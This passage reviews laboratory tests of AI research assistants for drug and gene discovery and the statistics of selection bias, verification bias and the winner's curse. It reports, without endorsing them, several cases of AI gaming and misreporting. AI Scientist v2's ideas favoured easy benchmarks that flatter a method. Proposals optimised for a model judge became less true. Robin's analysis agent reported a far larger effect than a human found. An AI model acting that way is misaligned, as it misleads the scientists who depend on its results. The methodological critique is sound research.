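Alongside the four new pairs, the researchers retested three from the first round, and all three stayed positive. In the first round, disulfiram with hydroxychloroquine had shown more synergy in cancer cells than in healthy ones, by 3.51 points, but in the retest it showed more in healthy cells, by 1.86 points. The researchers did not retest the top-scoring pair, itraconazole with atenolol.

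GPT-4's reasons were often poor, including its reason for the top-scoring pair. It proposed that itraconazole would disrupt the cancer cells' membranes. Itraconazole damages fungal membranes by blocking the production of ergosterol, which mammalian cells do not make. GPT-4 answered correctly when the researchers asked it about this directly. Another rationale relied on reducing stomach acid, which is irrelevant to breast cells in a dish. The positive score therefore supports the drug pair but not the proposed mechanism, so it gives little reason to expect the next idea based on that mechanism to work.

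Gottweis and colleagues tested seven of Co-Scientist's combinations in two leukaemia cell lines, using Bliss as well as HSA for the triple combinations. The responses were mostly synergistic in MOLM-13 cells, but in KG-1a cells some were synergistic and others antagonistic, meaning that the drugs weakened each other. KIRA6 looked best in KG-1a. A laboratory with only MOLM-13 cells would therefore have concluded that Co-Scientist was good at combinations and poor at new single drugs, while one with only KG-1a cells might have concluded the opposite.

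### Robin and the eye cells

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Robin, FutureHouse's assistant, to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, which causes vision loss. To choose an experiment, Robin reviewed 151 papers, then proposed and ranked ten disease mechanisms. The top-ranked mechanism concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina. These cells engulf the worn-out tips of the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis, but they do so less well in people with the disease. Robin proposed looking for drugs that would increase phagocytosis.

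Robin reviewed about 400 papers and proposed 30 existing drug candidates, which a model judge ranked. The researchers tested the top five against the solvent alone, and Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased phagocytosis. After seeing the data, Robin proposed a new list, and the researchers tested ten drugs from it. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which is approved in Japan for glaucoma.

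These figures may understate the number of failures. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), FutureHouse's announcement, reports ten candidates in the first round, not five. The preprint's list of compounds and doses fits the higher figure. It has 21 entries, two of which form a single candidate, making 20 candidates over the two rounds instead of 15. The discrepancy affects the hit rate but not the selection of ripasudil.

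The size of ripasudil's effect is also in doubt. Robin's data-analysis agent found that it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold over the solvent, while a human scientist's analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues describe only one difference in method, which is that the human subtracted a background signal. They say this signal was minimal, so subtracting it seems unlikely to explain the gap. Both analyses found that phagocytosis rose, but the smaller increase would make ripasudil a much less striking candidate.

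The experiment also does not show that ripasudil is better than Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20 micromolar, taking the doses from the literature and using the highest where there were several. They say that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

The cells also engulfed beads, which they would not meet in an eye. Robin had suggested fluorescently labelled tips of light-sensing cells, but the beads were easier to obtain. The beads glow once a cell has taken them in, but a drug could increase their uptake without increasing uptake of the material that matters in the disease. The cells came from an established laboratory line, ARPE-19. In a 2026 update to the announcement, Rodriques and colleagues report further validation in primary human cells, which are closer to those of a patient. The same organisation did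 that work, so it extends the original finding but is not an outside replication.

### Drug targets in the liver and amino acids in yeast

Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist to propose targets for treating liver fibrosis, a buildup of scar tissue, among the proteins that control which genes are active. Experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses, and the researchers tested drugs against the proposed targets in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells that reproduce some of the organ's structure. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. A researcher had also chosen two targets, but the drugs against them did not work.

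One of the successful drugs, the approved cancer drug vorinostat, is also on the list of compounds for Robin's eye experiments. This may be a coincidence, but Abdel-Rehim and colleagues saw a similar overlap when they put their breast cancer question to GPT-4, Gemini and PubMedGPT, a specialised medical model. The models proposed different pairs of drugs, but the same drugs often appeared in those pairs. If assistants tend to return to well-studied drugs that affect many processes in the cell, some will pass almost any cell test, whatever the disease.

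A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden was used to study brewer's yeast. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the system searched about 60,000 known relationships for logical rules, combined these with measurements of the chemicals in yeast cells, and generated 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids. After that, a language model designed experiments and turned them into instructions for laboratory robots. The results are therefore better evidence for this combined design than for language models as a source of hypotheses.

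Researchers selected hypotheses involving five amino acids and tested how each amino acid affected the growth of yeast under chemical stress. Arginine and caffeine together harmed the yeast more than expected from their separate effects. Glutamate made the cells more sensitive to a compound called spermine, but it did not build up inside them as the system had predicted, so the system's explanation was probably wrong. Contrary to other predictions, arginine did not rescue yeast from lithium, and glutamate did not protect it from formic acid.

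The formic acid result led to the system's main finding. After the team fed the new measurements back in, a statistical model identified another compound, aminoadipate, as a better explanation for resistance. In a new experiment, growth in formic acid improved by about 7% for each additional millimolar of aminoadipate. Because the hypothesis came before this experiment, the result is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to existing data.

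The system also kept a record of its failures, which assistants that rely on published papers don't have. When it later proposed that proline would protect yeast from formic acid, the hypothesis dropped down the list because the database already contained contrary measurements from an earlier experiment that had used proline as a control.

### Whether the findings were new

A laboratory test can show that a proposal works without showing that AI was needed to find it. Specialists have disputed the novelty of several of these results, and in each case whether the finding counts as new depends on how narrowly one defines it.

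Ghareeb and colleagues claim that Robin was the first to propose treating dry macular degeneration with ROCK inhibitors for their effect on phagocytosis. They acknowledge that other researchers had suggested these drugs for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. Robin's search had turned up a paper showing that the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 increases phagocytosis in sluggish retinal cells from human donors. The two remaining new steps, applying this effect to the dry form and moving from Y-27632 to a related drug that doctors already use in the eye, are useful but modest.

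Critics on social media called the result "obvious in retrospect". According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White, one of Robin's creators, took this as a sign that people found the idea believable, and replied that people can debate how obvious it was but it will help patients in the end. Patients have no reason to care whether a treatment was obvious, but nobody has yet tested whether this one will help them, and the team itself said that more validation was needed.

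Two other papers support the idea that ripasudil acts on these cells, but both concern scarring, so neither replicates the Robin study's result on phagocytosis. *Liposome Encapsulation Enhances Ripasudil Therapeutic Efficacy Against Proliferative Vitreoretinal Diseases* describes a drug screen that identified ripasudil because it suppresses a change in retinal pigment cells that leads to scarring. The drug, enclosed in tiny fatty capsules, also reduced scarring under the retina in a model of advanced macular degeneration. *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis* reports that ripasudil reduced the activity of genes involved in the same change.

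Co-Scientist's work on bacterial genes is harder to assess because the researchers already knew the answer. It concerned cf-PICIs, a family of mobile DNA elements that carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance and occur in many species of bacteria. They travel in particles like those of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Each particle has a protein shell that holds the DNA and a tail that attaches to the next bacterium. A tail usually fits only certain bacteria, so it was unclear how the same elements had spread so widely. The researchers had found by experiment, but not yet published, that the elements use tails from a variety of phages. Gottweis and colleagues report that after two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis gave the same explanation.

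Withholding an unpublished finding keeps a system from copying the answer, but the question can still contain clues to it. The researchers asked Co-Scientist how capsid-forming elements come to exist across bacterial species, which already indicated that the elements make their own shells and that their wide range needed explaining. Members of the same group had also reported in 2023 that these elements take their tails from phages. Co-Scientist only had to propose that the tails come from many different phages. That step still has some value, since it was correct and ranked first, but it is much smaller than working out the whole mechanism from nothing.

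It is also a single case, chosen by the researchers. To estimate how often Co-Scientist recovers a withheld finding, a study would have to test it on a series of unpublished results selected in advance and report every miss.

The sharpest dispute began in September 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a result from its new biology laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, a series of short DNA repeats sat beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. The arrangement, which Anthropic named ART, resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned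 into a gene-editing tool.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, a reverse transcriptase that copies RNA into DNA, and that Anthropic claims only the repeats and the extra protein as new. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the system's function is still unknown. Even so, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism with uses in gene therapy, though he called the finding preliminary. Early experiments suggest that the system may be programmable, but other scientists had not reviewed the preprint when the company announced it.

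Specialists' opinions differed. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating, in remarks that Anthropic released. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes a widely shared post by a biologist who objected that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, calls the find an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses, a fair summary of what the evidence supports so far.

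Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, made a more serious objection. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says he and his colleagues had studied the enzymes and their associated molecules for four years and had identified the repeats and the associated protein more than a year earlier. They had not published these findings. However, they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, sharing key findings with it in the process. He fears that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team has no access to them.

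The finding was new to the published literature, although Mestre's group already knew of it if he is right. The two accounts are compatible on this point but conflict on whether Claude found the pattern independently. The two teams' agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real if they found it separately, but much weaker evidence if one team's notes influenced the other's model. Amodei said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which makes it more plausible that a careful search would find such patterns without a leak.

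The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's scientists did not describe the exact prompts they used, so nobody outside the company can yet tell how much of the path the agents chose for themselves. Publishing the prompts and the agents' records would largely answer that question. Only an independent check of the training data could rule out the leak that Mestre suspects.

### What the counts can show

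The table gathers the counts from all these cases.

| System and subject | Proposals | Who chose what to test | Comparator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs | 30 top-ranked | Oncologists chose 5 | Non-leukaemia cell line | 3 of 5 reduced viability |
| Co-Scientist, drugs without prior evidence | A ranked list | Specialists chose 3 | Non-leukaemia cell line | 1 of 3 (KIRA6) |
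| Co-Scientist, drug combinations | 7 tested | Researchers | Expected effect of the separate drugs | Mostly synergy in one line, mixed in another |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | Ranked hypotheses | Experts chose 3 | 2 targets chosen by the researcher | 2 of 3, against 0 of 2 |
| Co-Scientist, gene transfer | Ranked hypotheses | Top-ranked idea | Unpublished finding | Match |
| Robin, first round | 30 | Researchers tested the top 5 (or 10) | Solvent | Y-27632 taken further |
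| Robin, second round | A new list | Researchers tested 10 | Solvent and Y-27632 | Ripasudil the best |
| GPT-4, first round | 12 pairs | All tested | Control pairs chosen by GPT-4 | 5 positive, 3 above both positive controls |
| GPT-4, second round | 4 pairs | All tested | Best single drug in each pair | 3 of 4 positive |
| Chalmers, yeast | 1,933 | Researchers chose 5 amino acids | Each treatment alone | Some interactions confirmed, others not |
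| Claude, enzymes | Over 200,000 genes | Agents picked 20 | Known systems | 1 new arrangement, function unknown |

These results don't support a ranking of the systems, because "success" means a lower cell count in one row, a synergy score above zero in another and a pattern of DNA in a third. Even within a row, there are too few results to estimate with much precision how often a system is right. With three successes in five, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 15% to 95%. With one in three, it runs from 1% to 91%. So although Co-Scientist appears to have done worse when it had to find drugs without prior evidence, the two rounds are compatible with equal success rates.

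The liver experiment is the only one in the table that compares AI choices with a scientist's. Two of the three AI-proposed targets worked, and neither of the researcher's two did. The experiment was too small to show that the AI chose better, whatever its outcome. If two of the five targets would have worked no matter who proposed them, there would be a 30% chance that both were in the AI group, because three of the ten possible pairs contain only AI targets. Even a perfect outcome, with all three AI targets working and both of the researcher's failing, would happen by chance one time in ten. Reliably telling a true success rate of 60% from one of 30% would take about 42 targets from each source.

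Most of these results also depended on human choices. Oncologists rejected 25 of the 30 leukaemia drugs, so the three successes reflect both Co-Scientist's selection and theirs. The oncologists might have done as well with 30 drugs from a textbook. The study did not test drugs that the same experts chose without Co-Scientist, or drugs drawn at random, so the AI's contribution remains unknown. In the GPT-4 study, the researchers tested everything the model proposed, which makes the results easier to credit to the AI, but they also had no randomly chosen pairs for comparison.

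### What a positive cell assay establishes

A positive result in a well-run assay shows that a substance, at a particular dose, changed a particular measurement in one kind of cell. Neither an AI judge nor a panel of experts can supply this kind of evidence, and it is enough to justify another experiment. The less often useless drugs would pass the same assay, the more a positive result raises the chance that the substance will be a useful treatment.

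In the breast cancer study, GPT-4's pairs contained 19 drugs, including allopurinol, which also served as a negative control. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues tested the other 18 singly and found that 12 were toxic to the cancer cells. Excluding results at the highest dose, 6 were toxic to the cancer cells and 8 to the healthy ones. Only 4 showed high specificity for the cancer cells. As a rough illustration, suppose that none of the 18 is a treatment for breast cancer, that every real treatment would pass, and that 5% of candidates are real treatments.

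| Requirement for a positive result | Ineffective drugs that pass | Chance that a drug that passes is a real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic to cancer cells at any dose tested | 12 of 18 | 7% |
| Toxic below the highest dose | 6 of 18 | 14% |
| Toxic, with high specificity for cancer cells | 4 of 18 | 19% |

These figures are only illustrative, because GPT-4 did not choose the drugs at random and some may yet turn out to work. They still show how much the definition of a positive result matters. Killing cancer cells at a high dose is almost no evidence that a drug will work, since many substances do that, but killing them at a low dose while sparing healthy cells is considerably stronger evidence.

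Effective treatments can also fail laboratory tests. Cyclophosphamide, an established cancer drug, had no effect in the dish because the liver must first activate it. A laboratory that relied on this assay alone would have rejected it. A negative result is therefore weak grounds for dropping a proposed drug if the drug needs something the dish lacks, such as another organ, an immune system or more time.

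Treating a patient is harder than treating cells in an assay, partly because the drug has to reach the right cells. The cells in Robin's assay sat in a solution of ripasudil, whereas in a patient they lie at the back of the eye. *Fibrotic Remodeling in Retinal Vascular Diseases* notes that doctors have used or evaluated ripasudil for conditions at the front of the eye, and that getting such small molecules to the back in effective, lasting amounts remains difficult. The team that put ripasudil into fatty capsules did so because it is unstable in the eye and because drugs of this kind do not stay there long. Ripasudil's safety record in glaucoma eye drops is also only partly reassuring if treating the retina requires a different dose or an injection.

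The assay may also measure a process that matters less to the disease than the hypothesis assumes. An increase in the number of beads cells engulf over three hours does not show that a patient would keep their sight for another five years. Reduced phagocytosis could contribute to macular degeneration, result from it, or accompany it, and restoring it would slow the disease only in the first case. A useful next experiment would test whether a dose of ripasudil that the eye can tolerate reaches the pigment cells in sufficient amounts, and whether those cells then clear real debris from the retina.

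## Selection bias in which proposals are tested

Every laboratory count of successful proposals so far covers only those that someone chose to test. If the tested proposals differ systematically from the untested ones, the count is a biased guide to the rest. This is selection bias. In the leukaemia experiment, oncologists picked five of Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked drugs, and three of the five reduced the viability of leukaemia cells. Applying that result to the other 25 drugs, or to Co-Scientist's proposals in general, requires assumptions about how the oncologists chose.

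### Four filters between a proposal and a published result

The result of testing a proposal normally becomes known only if the system ranks the proposal highly, an expert chooses it, testing it is practical, and someone decides to report the result. Each of these steps distorts a different quantity.

Ranking distorts estimates of the base rate, because only proposals near the top of the list reach a laboratory. *Hakken* (2026) is an extreme case. It describes a system that predicts missing links in a database of biomedical relations. From almost 3,000 prioritised hypotheses, biomedical experts chose three for an outside laboratory to test, all with a confidence above 0.8. Even if all three succeeded, the share of the 3,000 that could pass such tests might be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. Three successes also couldn't show whether hypotheses with higher confidence are more likely to succeed,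 because nobody tested any with low confidence for comparison.

When an expert chooses which proposals to test, the hit rate partly reflects the expert's judgment, which distorts estimates of the system's own performance. Molecular docking, in which a program estimates how well each molecule fits a protein, gives a rough idea of the effect. *El Agente Fármaco* (2026) includes a reanalysis of a docking screen of 1.7 billion molecules. Of the 174 molecules that researchers picked by hand, 45 were hits (25.9%), compared with 149 of the 776 picked automatically (19.2%). The hand-picked hits were also more potent. However, chance would produce a gap this large in the hit rates about one time in 20, and a group labelled "auto/manual" did no better than the automatic picks. If the gap is real, anyone who tested only the hand-picked molecules would have overstated the program's own hit rate by about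 a third.

Practical limits skew which claims a hit rate covers. Gottweis and colleagues call large-scale experimental validation infeasible and describe their cell experiments as an initial check with deliberately simple methods. Such a check suits a hypothesis that a drug kills cells within days but not one about slow decline over ten years, so the hit rate excludes the second kind.

An AI system can apply the same filter before any human sees its ideas, by proposing to test them mainly on easy benchmarks (standard tests), which makes a method look better than it is. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examined 1,000 ideas generated with AI Scientist v2, a system that proposes and runs machine-learning research. When the prompt included the best existing results, 350 ideas named a benchmark, and they clearly favored benchmarks on which existing methods already scored well.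 Without those results, 308 ideas named one, and their choices were spread more evenly across levels of difficulty.

Reporting distorts the published hit rate. Suppose that 20% of proposals would succeed, that many laboratories each test five, and that only laboratories with at least two successes publish. About a quarter of the laboratories would publish, and their average hit rate would be 45%, even though none had misreported a result. Reports can also leave the number of proposals tested unclear without any intent to hide it. For example, accounts conflict on whether Robin's first round tested five or ten candidates.

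### What three hits in five show about thirty drugs

Without assumptions about the 25 leukaemia drugs that the oncologists left out, the success rate over all 30 could be anywhere from 10% to 93%. It would be 3/30 if none of the 25 would have worked in the assay, and 28/30 if all of them would have, since two of the five tested drugs failed. Measuring those five more precisely would not narrow the range, because the missing information concerns the other drugs. For the full list of 2,300 approved drugs that Co-Scientist had to search, the same calculation gives 0.1% to 99.9%.

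The 95% confidence interval for three successes in five, about 15–95%, covers only the chance variation expected if the five drugs were a random sample. The oncologists used their judgement to choose the drugs, and the interval does not include the effect of that choice.

The range narrows if the experts' picks were at least as likely to succeed as the drugs they rejected. If the picks' true success rate was the observed 60%, at most 15 of the other 25 drugs would work, and the rate over all 30 would be between 10% and 60%. The first assumption seems reasonable for oncologists, but the upper limit rests on a rate measured in only five drugs.

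Docking research gives a rough idea of how many tests are needed for a stable hit rate. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) describes apparently the same 1.7-billion-molecule screen, in which researchers tested 1,521 molecules against one bacterial enzyme. When they drew smaller samples from those results, the hit rates converged only once a sample contained several hundred molecules. Drug proposals from an AI assistant may behave differently, but most published counts of tested proposals from such assistants are below 15.

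### Why missed true proposals stay invisible

In diagnostic testing, medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer. Doctors measure prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood and recommend a biopsy, the definitive test, only for men whose level exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. The biopsies show how many men above the threshold have cancer but provide little information about men below it, so nobody knows how many cancers the blood test misses.

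Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, giving the definitive test only to people with a positive first test makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. An AI assistant's ranking of proposals corresponds to the first test, and the laboratory experiment corresponds to the definitive one.

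One recent drug study shows how large the distortion can be, because its researchers also tested the compounds their software had not prioritised. *Target-driven machine learning–enabled virtual screening (TAME-VS) enables prioritization of AKR1C3 inhibitors* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 compounds designed to block AKR1C3, an enzyme that helps tumours resist chemotherapy. A machine-learning classifier, not a language model, prioritised 14 of them. The team made and tested all 41 and counted a compound as active if its IC50 was below 1 micromolar.

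| Compounds | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 14 prioritised | 13 | 1 |
| 27 others | 15 | 12 |

The classifier's picks had a hit rate of 93%, compared with 68% for the whole set. Fourteen compounds picked at random would do as well only about 1.5% of the time, so the ranking probably helped. However, much of the 93% hit rate was due to the quality of the chemists' designs, about two-thirds of which worked across the whole set.

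The classifier picked 14 compounds, including 13 of the 28 active ones, a sensitivity of 46%. That is close to the best possible for a list of 14. If the team had tested only those 14, the sensitivity would have appeared to be 100%, because no missed compounds would have been on record. The specificity would have appeared to be zero, because the only inactive compound on record would have been one the classifier had picked. The true specificity was 92%. The two most potent compounds were among the 27 that the classifier had passed over. A second version, trained on hand-checked data, later picked them out.

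Researchers can count the false proposals that fail in the laboratory, but they get no data on true proposals ranked too low to be tested. These ranking mistakes stay hidden unless another group happens to test the same ideas. A system that learns from its results can also keep repeating them, because it gets no feedback on the kinds of proposals it ranks low. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) warns that a pool of hypotheses can converge too early if selection removes alternatives before anyone has adequately explored them.

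Medical researchers often overlooked the bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals, and another that found unrecognised bias of this kind in 26% of 145 studies.

Statisticians can correct for verification bias if some people with negative first tests also get the definitive test. The usual method, from Begg and Greenes, assumes that among people with the same first result, those who did not get the definitive test resemble those who did. Simulations for the article on prostate testing showed that these corrections are inadequate when a study contains few false negatives. Studies of an AI assistant's proposals often contain none, because nobody tested the low-ranked proposals. An oncologist may also pick a drug for reasons not reflected in any score, and then the tested drugs will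 not resemble untested drugs of the same rank.

### The winner's curse

Selection also inflates the score of the top-ranked proposal. When scores are noisy, the top-scoring item tends to be worse than its score suggests, an effect called the winner's curse.

Let m be a proposal's true merit, measured from the average of all proposals, and let e be the error in scoring it. The observed score, also measured from the average, is s = m + e. Suppose that m and e are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances V_m and V_e. The expected merit of a proposal with score s is then:

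E(m | s) = s × V_m / (V_m + V_e)

If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, because m and e then have the same distribution and each accounts for half of a lead on average. The same holds for the highest-scoring proposal, because once its own score is known, the other scores add no information about its merit. Its expected merit is therefore half its observed lead over the average.

In a pool of 30 proposals where merit and scoring error have equal variances, the top score would average about 2.9 standard deviations of merit above the mean. The proposal with that score would have an expected merit of about 1.4, while the best proposal in the pool, which may be ranked lower, would average about 2.0. The ranking is useful, since a random pick would average zero, but the top score is about twice the proposal's expected merit. In a pool of 3,000, the top score would average about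 5.0 and the expected merit would be about 2.5. A larger pool therefore tends to yield a better top-ranked proposal, but also a larger gap between its score and its merit.

Real judges are probably noisier. The fraction in the formula equals the square of the correlation between score and merit, so equal variances imply a correlation of 0.71. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, no model judge's correlation with scientists' ratings exceeded 0.35. If a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with true merit, the top proposal would keep only 12% of its lead.

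The formula also assumes that errors are unrelated to merit, and results can be worse when they are related. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, had language models propose claims about how design choices in neural networks interact. Tables of completed experiments could confirm or refute every claim exactly. When the researchers optimised a system for a model judge's ratings of novelty and quality, the ratings rose for all three models they tried, but the share of claims that were true fell by 46–68%. The judge may have rated some claims as novel because they were false. This shows that selecting for a judge's approval can make proposals less likely to be true, though the size of the drop may not carry over to other systems because the finding comes from only one.

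The winner's curse also affects laboratory measurements. Ripasudil performed best of the drugs in Robin's second round, so its measured effect is probably due partly to favourable error, and a repeat measurement would tend to be lower. The repeat avoids this bias unless it is also selected for being high.

### Auditing the proposals that nobody chose

A team can measure much of the bias by adding a few tests, as long as it plans them before seeing any results. It first needs a complete list of the proposals, with each one's rank, score and reason for selection or rejection. Without this list, nobody can later tell which set of proposals the tested ones were drawn from. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, call the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal" and envisage a record that links each result to the hypothesis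 behind it. To measure selection bias, such a record would also need to include untested hypotheses.

The team then tests a random sample of the proposals it would otherwise drop. Suppose the leukaemia researchers had tested the oncologists' five drugs plus a random five of the other 25, and one of the extra five had worked. Each extra drug represents five of the 25, so that one success counts as five. Adding the three successes among the oncologists' picks gives an estimated success rate of (3 + 5)/30, or 27%, across all 30 drugs. This is less than half the 60% rate among the oncologists' picks.

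This is a case of a general rule that weights each result by the chance of selection. For N proposals, the estimate is:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ (y_i / p_i)

Here y_i is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, p_i is the probability that the team would test proposal i, and the sum runs over the tested proposals. The oncologists' picks have p = 1, and the other drugs have p = 5/25. A team can give middle-ranked proposals a better chance of being tested than those at the bottom and still get an unbiased estimate, provided it knows every probability and none is zero. Without a random draw, a rejected drug has no chance of being tested, and weighting cannot make up for the missing data.

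Five extra tests would still leave a wide margin of error. If one of the five drugs worked, the 95% confidence interval would be 1 to 16 working drugs among the 25, or a success rate of 13% to 63% over all 30. If two of ten worked, the estimate would still be 27%, but the range would narrow to 17% to 50%. Even if none of five extra drugs worked, as many as 11 of the 25 might. The problem is worse in large pools. If a team tested ten of 3,000 rejected hypotheses, each hit would represent 300 hypotheses and raise the estimate by ten percentage points. Such a team would need a larger sample or a narrower question, such as how many of the top 100 would succeed.

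It should also define a hit in advance, because whether a ranking worked depends partly on that definition. In the docking data that *El Agente Fármaco* covers, hit rates fell steadily from the best-ranked molecules to the worst under one definition. They did not under a broader definition, because the additional hits were concentrated among the worst-ranked molecules.

Tests of low-ranked AI proposals are easiest to find where testing takes almost no work. In one of Yang and Shi's set-ups, Claude Sonnet drafted 30 claims and kept ten. Since the tables also contained the answers for the rejected claims, the researchers could compare the model's choice with random picks from the same 30. They scored each set by how many more of its claims were true than a panel of other models had expected, and Sonnet's choice beat the random picks by 1.55 claims per run. The researchers made this comparison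 after seeing their main results, and most of the gain came from about ten recurring claims. The result is still direct evidence that a model can sometimes choose among its own proposals better than chance, though in a field far from medicine.

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues avoided this selection bias by testing all 12 of GPT-4's first drug pairs in the laboratory, which is practical only for a short list. The published tests of Co-Scientist and Robin do not include a random sample of rejected proposals, so nobody knows how many good candidates their rankings missed.

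### Comparison groups and blinding

A random audit estimates how often a system's proposals succeed, but testing whether the system improves on other ways of choosing proposals requires proposals from other sources. *Budget-Constrained Compound Library Prioritization with Risk Awareness and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends testing the system's picks alongside random or diversity-matched picks and picks from the laboratory's existing selection process.

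Testing randomly chosen candidates shows how often an assay produces hits without any skill in selection. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a target, and received laboratory results after each round. The agents' hit rate rose from 0 to 42%, while random sequences stayed at 0% in every round, so the improvement can't be due to the assay becoming easier to pass. It could still come mostly from the laboratory feedback, which a simpler algorithm might have used equally well.

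Comparing a system only with random picks sets a low bar, because a simple method can beat them too. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested the language model Qwen3.6-27B on CRISPR screens, which alter many genes to find the ones that matter. In one set of results, the model's hit rate was 2.65 times the rate from random picks, slightly below the 2.87 times of a simple baseline built on earlier hits. In another, it was 4.97 times the random rate, well above the baseline's 3.22.

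Removing the language model from an otherwise identical process measures its contribution most directly. *CADS* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulated screens based on real gene data. The process combined a language model that proposed genes, a rule for retesting promising ones, and random picks to fill any empty places. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, each screen yielded 2.95 true discoveries on average, of which the model had proposed 2.15 first. Without the model, the process still yielded 2.60, because random picks filled the model's places and found hits too. The model therefore added only 0.35 discoveries per screen (95% interval −1.05 to 1.75). A fixed ranking of genes by their importance in other cell lines yielded 12.65.

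The same study contains a likely case of the winner's curse. Chen and colleagues tried a longer prompt that listed the genes already tested. With Qwen, the prompt added 2.55 discoveries in the first 20 runs. This result stood out, so they chose Qwen as their main comparison. In 50 new runs, the gain was 0.74, with an interval that included zero. Part of the drop may come from a change in design, since they asked every model for the same number of genes in the new runs.

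Testing proposals chosen by human experts alongside the AI's shows whether the system improves on what specialists would do anyway. *MoLRSI* (2026) compares 107 possible antibiotics selected by an AI agent with 241 selected by experts. These groups are far larger than those in Co-Scientist's liver experiment, which had three and two targets, but the difference between them was not tested statistically. *Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design* (2026) compares a researcher alone, an agent alone and the two together in designing proteins that attach to a target. In computer predictions, the researcher and agent together had a hit rate of 9.33%, against 5.06% for the researcher alone.

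Of the designs that stood out in that experiment's laboratory binding test, 15% came from the researcher, 20% from the researcher and agent together, 32% from the agent alone and 32% from a variant of the joint approach. These figures are shares of the successes, not success rates, so a group that submitted more designs would have a larger share even if its designs were no better.

People who run the assay should not know who or what proposed each sample. If they do, they may repeat a failed measurement more readily for a candidate they believe in. Coded labels are usually enough to prevent this.

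The system also must not have access to the results. *El Agente Fármaco* describes a selection exercise in which the prompt called the choice of 50 compounds blinded, although the database contained the experimental outcomes and the system had already analysed them in the same conversation. The selection query used only the ranks, so the outcomes probably did not affect this choice, but the exercise was not an independent test. *Budget-Constrained Compound Library Prioritization with Risk Awareness and Uncertainty Quantification* suggests a safer procedure in which an outside group supplies the molecules and withholds the results until the system has submitted its ranking.

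### When expert selection is the right choice

The leukaemia researchers were looking for a drug, and for that aim, asking oncologists which ones to test was sensible. If the rate over all 30 drugs were 27%, five random picks would produce 1.3 hits on average, compared with the three hits from the oncologists' picks. A laboratory that can run only five tests has little reason to test drugs its specialists consider hopeless.

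The claim that Co-Scientist and a group of oncologists found three drugs that act on leukaemia cells needs no audit, but a claim that measures the system itself, such as that Co-Scientist's drug proposals work 60% of the time, does. A decision to drop the oncologists because the process has worked so well also needs an audit, since their choices may be the reason for its success.

A laboratory can pursue both aims by reserving a fixed share of its tests, perhaps one in five, for proposals drawn at random from those it rejected. In the leukaemia example, moving one test from a drug with a 60% chance of success to one with a 20% chance lowers the expected number of hits by 0.4. In return, the laboratory learns whether its selection discards good candidates, and it may find one, as Qiao and colleagues did when they found their two most potent compounds outside the first selection.

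Testing proposals at random is easy to justify in cell experiments but not in clinical trials, because patients should not receive a treatment that specialists consider unpromising just to improve an estimate. Diagnostic research has the same limit, since giving every patient the definitive test may be clinically or ethically inappropriate. A team that plans to rely on a system's ranking in a clinical setting therefore has to do most of its random testing in the laboratory.

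## Audits of AI systems that analyse their own evidence

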